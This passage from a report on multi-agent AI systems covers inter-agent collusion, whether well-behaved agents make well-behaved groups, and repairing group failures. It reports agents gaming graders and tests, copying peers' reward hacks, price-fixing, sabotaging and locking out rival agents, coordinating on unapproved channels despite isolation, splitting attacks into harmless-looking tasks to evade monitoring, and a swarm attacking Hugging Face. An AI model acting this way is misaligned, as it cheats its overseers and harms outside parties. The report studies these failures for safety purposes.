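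So on this measure, adding an isolated witness probably gives an advantage over questioning one agent well, but adding an opponent doesn't. All of these results assume agents with unlimited computing power and precisely defined questions, so they don't establish which method works best in practice. Shamir's method also requires the question to be written in a special algebraic form, while a debate can use ordinary language.

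The two provers can even be identical, with the same weights and goals, and agree on every answer beforehand, and the verifier will still catch them. This kind of check depends on the provers having separate contexts, so they don't need to be different models. A company could use it by asking two copies of an agent about different parts of a job and comparing their answers with each other and with the records.

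But the method catches only lies that can't be made consistent. It works on the four points because no set of colours can pass every test. A false account of a contract may be consistent. If two copies overlook the exception on page 3, they will both report that the cap covers data breaches, and comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

### Whether advanced agents would collude

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks that having many equally powerful AIs with different goals wouldn't protect people, because very capable AIs could cooperate so well that they would act as one. They might read one another's code, confirm that a promise was genuine, and agree on a joint goal that gave each of them at least as much as it could get by competing. The bargain would not include people. A critic that could make such a bargain with a drafter would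 have a reason to approve a harmful plan.

This kind of bargain may be difficult for systems like today's, because their goals aren't written in readable code and an agent could lie about which code it was running. But agents don't need to read code to collude. They might trade approvals, or behave alike because they are copies of one model.

Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems that answer questions. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists six conditions that make collusion easier, the opposite conditions that disrupt it, and design choices that produce those opposite conditions.

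| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | A designer can |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few have to take part | Many have to take part | Ask several systems for proposals |
| **Effect of a refusal** | The plan works without everyone | One refusal ruins the plan | Use several critics, any of which can expose a deception |
| **Similarity** | They share histories and aims | Their histories and aims differ | Reward proposers and critics for opposite results |
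| **Communication** | Any two can talk | Information passes only through a few channels | Permit only the connections a task needs |
| **Repetition** | They meet repeatedly and see one another's choices | Each decision stands alone and others see little of it | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier problems |
| **Shared knowledge** | All of them know that these conditions hold | They don't know the situation they are in | Give each system only the information for its own task |

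The fifth condition follows from the earlier pricing game, in which two suppliers' agents had a reason to keep prices high only if they were likely enough to meet again. A critic that reviews one proposal and then stops can't get a favour in return later.

Using several critics helps most if they differ, since copies of one model might all stay silent about the same plan.

Drexler argues that his design choices are practical and that designers will often want them anyway. They suit a service that answers separate questions. But companies building large groups of agents have often chosen near-identical copies, a shared message board and a long-running task, which meet several of the conditions that make collusion easier. Diversity and isolation cost money and may make a group worse at its work.

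Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree most about whether people can enforce such conditions on agents much more capable than themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways to exchange messages even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. A developer therefore can't assume its agents are isolated just because it intended them to be. A more careful developer might have closed the gaps, so isolation may still be possible. Drexler's argument is stronger for a few separate question-answering systems than for a swarm that works together for days, and current experiments can't show how well it would hold up in either case if the agents were superintelligent.

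### Noticing that a source is lying

Checking can fail without collusion if agents believe whatever their peers tell them. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a simulated world it couldn't observe. The agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied about important facts at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

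The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could work out which scout was lying. If one scout reports that a road is clear and another that it is blocked, the agent knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third also reports it blocked, the agent has a reason to distrust the first. Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies. One was to believe every scout, and the other was to ignore a scout once two others had contradicted it.

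Newer models did better across the scenarios Anthropic tried. In the route-finding task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the liar lied more often, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The test was fairly easy, though, because the liar followed a script and didn't adapt to the other scouts' reports.

Training agents to be more suspicious wouldn't be a complete solution. In Anthropic's earlier test, one agent held a fact that the rest of the group needed, so the group had to trust a lone member against an apparent consensus. A rule that discards any report contradicted by two others would exclude that agent's evidence as well as a liar's. Anthropic points out that people handle this problem with institutions. Courts, for example, treat testimony from interested parties with caution but still protect a lone witness. Agents that meet for a single task, by contrast, have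 no record of who has been reliable.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In a Google DeepMind study published on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express, agents did notice wrongdoing. To see how a large group would collaborate, the researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, some of them unsolved. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof its automatic grader accepted.

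The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it and reject the submission, but only the grader enforced this, and it had a flaw. In the first 57 minutes, the group correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found how to get a false proof accepted, and within another 27 minutes the group had submitted "solutions" to the remaining 34. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how the study divided the agents into four types.

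| Type | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on the problems without noticing |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 24 tried to stop the cheating and 14 took part in it. All 38 ran on the same model, so copies of a model don't always make the same choice. They had different assigned personas and had read different messages, which may explain the different choices.

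The competition's rules put pressure on honest agents. The first accepted submission closed a problem permanently, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and then have another agent close the problem with a false one. Some agents also saw false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the cheating recurred in independent runs, though the percentages come from one case.

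The whistleblowers did much of what a good reviewer should do. One inspected the library, worked out what had happened and warned three others privately. Another confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and sent a bug report. Others proposed repairs, stopped work in protest or asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

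None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent complaints through a channel they believed led to the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. They had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. The cheating also happened so fast that most of the group never learned about it.

Drexler expects that a single critic may be enough to disrupt a deception, but a critic can protect the result only if someone with the power to change it acts on the objection. Here 24 agents objected, and the false proofs still stood because the grader's decision was final and no agent or person acted on the objections.

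The DeepMind researchers recommend that people monitor the agents' communication channels rather than cut them off, and that penalties grow with repeated offences. The library and messages spread the cheat, but they also let other agents discover it and raise the alarm. The researchers add that agents without a permitted channel may create a hidden one.

This is a good argument for monitored communication, but it doesn't show that agents need to see everything. Without a shared library, each agent would have had to find the flaw for itself, and the cheating would probably have spread more slowly. The organisers could have withheld new proofs from the library until a separate reviewer inspected them. That would have kept a record for people to examine without giving every agent a working example of the cheat.

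How much a reviewer helps depends on whether others act on its warnings. In the opening arithmetic, if a reviewer notices 90% of errors but half of its warnings are ignored, only 45% of errors are removed, and a ten-step task succeeds 89.5% of the time instead of 98.0%. In DeepMind's run, the organisers read none of the warnings in time, so the 34 false solutions went through as if no agent had objected.

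## Whether well-behaved members make a well-behaved group

When agents in a group break rules, as 14 of the 100 did in DeepMind's run, they might have done the same alone. Researchers can't attribute the violations to the group without knowing how the same model behaves alone under the same instructions. It also helps to know how a single agent behaves with the same text in its context, because an agent influenced by a colleague's message might have responded the same way to those words in its own old notes.

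### Copying a colleague's shortcut

Vaid (2026) made both comparisons across 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code that treats particular test inputs as special cases, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

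When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that worked in rounds. Every agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures probably overstate the effect of imitation. Agents in the live teams weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat, and a problem that tempted one member to cheat may well have tempted the others even without an example to copy. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

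| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example still made a large difference to all three models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, even though the agents in that row hadn't seen any cheating. Vaid traced a similar difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams had an empty record and didn't receive the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated, so being in a team made little difference by itself.

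Whose cheat the agents saw also mattered less than seeing one at all. Vaid showed some agents an accepted cheat presented as a teammate's work, and showed others the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents who saw it as a teammate's work cheated, and so did 72 of the 84 who saw it as their own. A single agent that rereads its own accepted work is therefore almost as likely to cheat. But in a group, one agent's cheat can enter the context of every member that opens the record.

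Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results went on to cheat. Agents seem to treat the word "accepted" as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest code can pass.

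Warnings worked better if they came early. When a record without labels included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This may be one reason the whistleblowers in DeepMind's run had so little effect, since the grader had already accepted the proofs they objected to.

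Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

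Some of that cheating wasn't imitation. In the first round, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen a cheat, but about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail is one cause. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none of the agents with an empty record did. On a second problem, no agents in the networks cheated, so one bad example doesn't spread on every problem.

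Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, at a rate of 70% compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. The habit therefore seems to depend mostly on what is in an agent's context.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much weaker effect. They put three agents in a team with a scripted fourth member and gave each agent a different problem with one faulty test. The scripted member either said that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

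| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

The average rose by only about three points because several models' behavior was settled before the peer's message arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message, while the Claude models usually read it and never cheated. DeepSeek had usually not yet chosen whether to cheat when the message arrived, and its behavior changed a lot in both directions.

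The two studies also gave agents different rules. Vaid's instructions banned special cases, while Ozer and colleagues banned only changes to the test file and added pressure by telling agents that they had already failed three times. Most of Ozer and colleagues' agents were therefore badly behaved from the start, which makes their study a weaker test of whether a group corrupts good members. But it supports Vaid's finding that being in a team does little by itself. With a silent peer, DeepSeek cheated 78.3% of the time, compared with 77.5% when it worked alone in the researchers' earlier study.

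The scripted peer's excuse spread too. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that heard from the cheating peer described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% of those that heard nothing. Some called it "the team norm", though only one member had mentioned cheating.

### When no agent holds the whole problem

A group can also behave badly without a bad example. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to groups running on the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for a proposal that would meet a client's goal, such as raising a regional bank's profits. The researchers based these ten on cases where US regulators had accused real companies of pursuing the goal illegally.

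The other two tasks were to produce software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Another model scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, meaning how well it followed the constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its Claude models should behave. Groups running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on business value but worse on ethics, where their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned full marks, but without the refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. People who didn't know which system had written a proposal also rated the single agents' work as more ethical, by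 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Much of the problem came from dividing the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents assigned to financial projections or web searches did their part without considering them. A single agent always saw the whole proposal and considered whether it was ethical. An ethical constraint can be lost in a handover, just like the definition on page 3 of the supply contract.

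When an agent objected, the others often ignored it and then left it out of their emails. The final author therefore heard mostly from agents willing to help. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

To separate the group's effect from the effect of assigning roles, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to imagine the members' discussion before writing, but the gap remained. They also tested 90 groups of 3 to 16 agents and found that how the agents were connected made little difference.

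The choice of model mattered much more. The table shows the group's ethics score minus the single agent's, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and groups on two kinds of task. On the third, both became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when alone, so its groups had little room to score lower.

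People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Anderson describes a hacking group called GTG-1002 that used Claude to break a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because no single task revealed the purpose. Each agent behaved acceptably given what it could see, but together they carried out a campaign that each should have refused to take part in.

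### Three agents rewriting one program

Agents can damage one another's work even if each faithfully follows reasonable instructions. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked three agents running on the same model to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a service that runs on a server) within four hours. Each had a different target language, and none knew about the others at the start.

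Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept stopping their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. In some runs one agent won by locking out the rest, and in others all but one gave up. The remaining runs ended in a truce or didn't settle.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide.

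This is a large improvement, but more capable models weren't consistently more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked rivals out and restored their access later. A more capable agent can take forceful action more quickly, so a truce might come too late if the agent has already shut down a service that customers depend on.

Some truces also took the decision away from users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the fastest, without asking their users whether speed was what mattered. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own version. The losing agents gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

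People caused the original problem by giving contradictory instructions. But a single agent with all three instructions would have had the contradiction in its context from the start and could have asked which language to use. The separate agents saw their work disappear and had to guess why. They also had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out, control that a careful company would avoid giving them. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how such a conflict escalates, but not to how often one would start in a well-run company.

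### Fixed prices and a flooded queue

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods with a wholesale price of 10. Anthropic told each agent to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

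Theory predicts that larger groups should find this harder. Suppose n sellers charge a high price and share the profit equally. One that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole profit once, after which the price falls to cost for good. With δ again standing for the chance of another round, keeping the price high pays when

(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers need a chance of at least 67%, and eight need at least 87.5%. Anthropic reports collusion but doesn't say whether it became less common as groups grew.

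Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price, just above 10, if they competed fiercely. The explicit agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence.

Each agent did what its owner asked, and only the buyers lost. Using a single agent for all the sellers wouldn't help the buyers either, since it could charge the high price without having to reach an agreement.

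Training also affects how readily agents collude. Anderson reports that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest, Vending Bench Arena, after Anthropic had trained it to succeed in business and resist hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

In the third experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. They had no way to coordinate, so they wrote scripts that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

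This is the same problem as in the earlier example of two companies checking a supplier's website. One script at that speed makes 108,000 requests an hour, so a modest number of agents can overwhelm a system without meaning to harm it. A single agent submitting all the jobs would have no rivals to get ahead of.

Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on rules could prevent such overload, depending on the agents' goals and their model's tendency to cooperate. But it doesn't report the queue or pricing results by model, so the progress in the codebase experiment doesn't prove that newer models collude less or share resources better.

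### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents than any of these experiments except Vaid's networks, and nobody designed it. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which served as proof of success. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent assigned one of those programs could pass only by cheating.

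Many of those agents started looking for a way to cheat, and some found one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But the agents had read ExploitGym's research paper and thought the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had already seen it. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI hadn't turned on, and some attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked.

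By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, which accounted for about 60% of the messages and files on the board. One agent with an unusually large budget had become a coordinator. During its active periods it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator.

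The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which sometimes heavily pressured agents to run experiments that could help the group but not the agents themselves. Andrew Hall, who works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, found this sacrifice for the group one of the most striking parts of the investigation, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. They most often said they joined to learn how to trick the scorer, but many also wanted to help their peers. Anderson reproduces a trace from OpenAI's presentation in which an agent justifies continuing with the words "peers doing it". At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

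These stated reasons may not be the real ones. An agent that would have cheated anyway could have mentioned its peers as an excuse. Vaid's experiments are more convincing on this point because they changed what agents saw and measured how the agents behaved.

### What the agents might have done alone

The agents on the message board wanted to cheat before they became a group. As Anderson points out, they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way around their task. This makes it less alarming that nearly all the agents active on the board joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 were at most a few per cent of the total. The rest may have been better behaved, or they may just never have found the board.

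OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for the tests and was using models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests than usual. Wijk and colleagues think the filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many steps of the attack. Removing such safeguards makes it easier for a single agent to misbehave, as well as for a group.

Training could explain some of the cooperation. OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and test runs, and believes this taught them to defer to one another. An agent that received an assignment on the board might have treated it as a legitimate instruction. In that case, obedience would explain its behaviour better than loyalty to the group or a wish to copy its peers.

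Nearly all the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and other models might have given up sooner. But agents from another company have also coordinated without permission. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

The evidence about the group is also less complete than the figures make it seem. The AI agents that read about 1,300 transcripts for Wijk and colleagues ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called their analysis "very credulous" because the attacking agents' reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it largely to the week of the attack.

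Some security specialists see the episode as a more ordinary failure. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's response. There is a good case for this, since agents had been using unapproved message boards since May and OpenAI removed one without noticing what it was. Software with too much access and no monitoring can do great damage whether it consists of one agent or a thousand. On this view, the lesson is to fix the access and the monitoring, and talk of a swarm distracts from both.

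But poor security explains only why the agents were able to attack, not why hundreds of them chose to. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company blamed four patterns of behaviour. Three of them, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, are cheating on tests, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, and communicating without permission. Only the third needs a group, since an agent can cheat or persist alone.

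The group's clearest contribution was to let agents use discoveries they hadn't made. Suppose that each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to attack a company. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

On average, 1.2 agents find a way to attack. Now suppose the agents post what they find on a shared board, and 700 of them will use any method that appears there. The chance of an attack is still 70%, but an attack now involves 700 agents instead of one or two. A developer therefore can't rely on isolation alone to prevent an attack, though isolation can keep it much smaller.

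Sharing probably raised the chance of success as well, because the agents built on one another's partial results. They could also run experiments that are useless to a single agent, which stops running when it submits its task and so can't learn from the scorer's response. In a group, the other agents can use that response. Wijk and colleagues think that even with much more time, a single agent probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones. But they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group also never found a cheat that it trusted.

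A direct test would give the same impossible tasks to two sets of agents running on the same model, one with a message board and one without, and count how many in each set attacked an outside company. Wijk and colleagues could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, even for its own researchers.

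## Whether groups can be governed, trained and repaired

A group of agents that fails can still be worth using if people can find the fault and keep it from recurring. They might repair part of the group, set rules for the whole group, or train the agents to work together. So far, researchers know more about how groups fail than about how to prevent those failures.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

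In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records from seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. Six experts helped to label what went wrong. They compared their labels and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference bases its failure categories on 150 records and applies them to more than 1,600.

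The result is a list of 14 types in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures found.

| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Design of the system, 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents, 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
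| Checking the work, 23.5% | Checking it wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Most of these failures can also happen to an agent working alone, which may repeat steps, drift from its task or stop too early. Only ignoring another agent's input and withholding information from another agent clearly require a group, and together they make up 2.7% of the total. But the labels describe what a failure looked like, not what caused it. For example, an agent may repeat a step because another agent's note didn't mention that the step was finished.

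Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev without changing the model it ran on. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a check of the finished program against the user's original request raised it by 15.6 points. Both repairs are easy to make, and the second addresses the poor checking involved in a large share of failures. But some of the gain from the second may come from the extra computation that checking uses, and a single agent could also check its program against the request.

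Different kinds of groups fail in different ways. The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information and work for different people. Three of the 14 failure types, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't arise in the same form among these agents. They also fail in new ways, such as never discovering that one of them has a useful ability. A company that hires outside agents therefore can't rely on a list of failures drawn up for agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace.

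Some failures are more mundane. *MASLab* (2025) examines AgentVerse, a system in which a model first recruits a set number of agents. With a 14-billion-parameter model, 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems were formatting errors that stopped the system from producing a final answer. Ordinary software can detect such errors and ask for another attempt, so these faults are among the easier ones to repair.

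### Which agent was at fault

Knowing the type of failure doesn't tell an engineer which agent to change. Suppose a group wrongly tells the buyer that the cap on liability covers data breaches. The agent that read the definitions left the exception on page 3 out of its summary. The agent assigned to clause 14 didn't ask whether there were exceptions. The orchestrator didn't compare the two reports with the contract.

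An engineer could look for the fault by correcting one step, running the rest again and checking whether the answer comes out right. In this case, correcting any one of the three steps might be enough, so the test might not identify a single step as the cause. The engineer can still choose the cheapest repair, but the test does little to help an insurer or a court decide who pays, especially if the three agents belong to different companies.

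The test also takes many runs, because agents behave differently each time. Suppose the group succeeds 40% of the time, and correcting one message would raise that to 60%. By the usual statistical standard, the engineer needs about 95 runs with each version of the message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten suspect messages against the same baseline would take more than a thousand runs.

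Studying single cases closely takes less work. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did this with groups of agents that estimate the probability of future events. In one case, criticism from other agents led the group to drop a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. The same repair wouldn't have suited both groups, because the first needed to protect dissent and the second had too little of it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think it is feasible to predict a group's most likely failures from its design, but a few cases can't establish that.

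An engineer can also look for warning signs that separate failed runs from successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies Cemri and colleagues' list to AI agents that carry out investigations. The clearest sign of a failed run was an agent approving incorrect work.

| Model | Failed runs with a wrong approval | Successful runs with a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
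| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

If half of all runs fail, a Gemini run that contains a wrong approval has an 82.5% chance of having failed. For the other two models the chance is only about 65%, so if an engineer investigated every run with a wrong approval, about a third of those runs would have succeeded. Finding a wrong approval also does little to help the engineer locate the original mistake, since the agent that approved the work may not have produced it.

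### Whether readable messages help

Supporters of groups hope that people can find faults by reading what agents write to one another. The attack on Hugging Face was a hard test of this, because Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to work out what the agents had done. At one minute each, a person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files, not counting any agent's private reasoning.

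Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that nobody could have understood the records without relying heavily on AI tools. He concluded that researchers have no good way to understand or oversee what a swarm is doing or trying to achieve.

A single agent doing the same amount of work would also leave far more text than anyone could read, but its record would be in order.

When agents exchange only a few messages, those messages make errors easier to find. An engineer can compare the summary of the contract's definitions with page 3 in a few minutes and see that the exception is missing. If a single agent overlooks the exception while reading, its record may not show where the mistake happened. A small group with few handovers is therefore probably easier to debug than one agent, while a large group that talks freely is probably harder.

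### Fixed checks between agents

Software can check some handovers between agents without help from a person or another model. *Maat* (2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules whenever one agent passes work to the next. The system checks that required fields are present, that names and other details match earlier messages, and that the agent has stayed within its role. It can also stop a run that is going badly.

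A rule of this kind could require every report on clause 14 to list the exceptions to the cap. The agent could no longer leave the field blank, but it could still falsely write "none", and the software couldn't detect the error. *Maat* draws a conceptual match between its rules and several of Cemri and colleagues' failure types, but doesn't present it as proof that the rules prevent those failures.

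Fixed checks work much better when software can verify the substance of the work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. In one line of research it covers, models had to plan trips that met many conditions at once, such as a budget and a set of dates. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding outside programs that checked the plans raised the best result to about 65%.

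This gain came from reliable checks, which a single agent can use as easily as a group. Albayaydh and colleagues also found that adding more machinery around a model doesn't always make it more reliable. Only two of the 27 papers they reviewed dealt mainly with coordination between agents, so the review is much better evidence about agents in general than about groups.

### Job titles and committees

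To encourage cooperation, Anthropic tried three sets of instructions with the groups of agents it had asked to build a fantasy game. One simply told the agents to form teams. Another named the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The three versions produced similar results. All the games were hard to learn, had baffling interfaces and ran at speeds that didn't suit a human player. How the agents coordinated depended much more on the model than on the organisation. This is not very surprising, because a job title in a prompt doesn't change what an agent can do or is allowed to do.

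Anthropic also measured how far agents worked on one another's files. For each file that an agent contributed to, the measure takes the share of the code that others wrote. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more of the code. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Its score is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

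so it works mostly on files of its own. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which merged most of their changes, had low scores too. Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to build separate parts, but it is no help where two agents need to change the same part.

Agents can also organise themselves too much. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes 50 agents that had three hours to build a colony in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group then abandoned many of its ambitious plans and became cautious. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The researchers said this resembled what they had seen in groups of coding agents. This is an anecdote from one game, with no single agent for comparison, but it suggests that agents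 free to choose their own structure may choose an inefficient one.

Cursor got better results by changing the software its agents work in. In an earlier version, according to The Decoder, one agent was assigned to resolve conflicts between the others' changes, and it caused more delays than it removed. Two planners would also unknowingly build the same thing in different places and in different ways, which is the danger Yan warned of.

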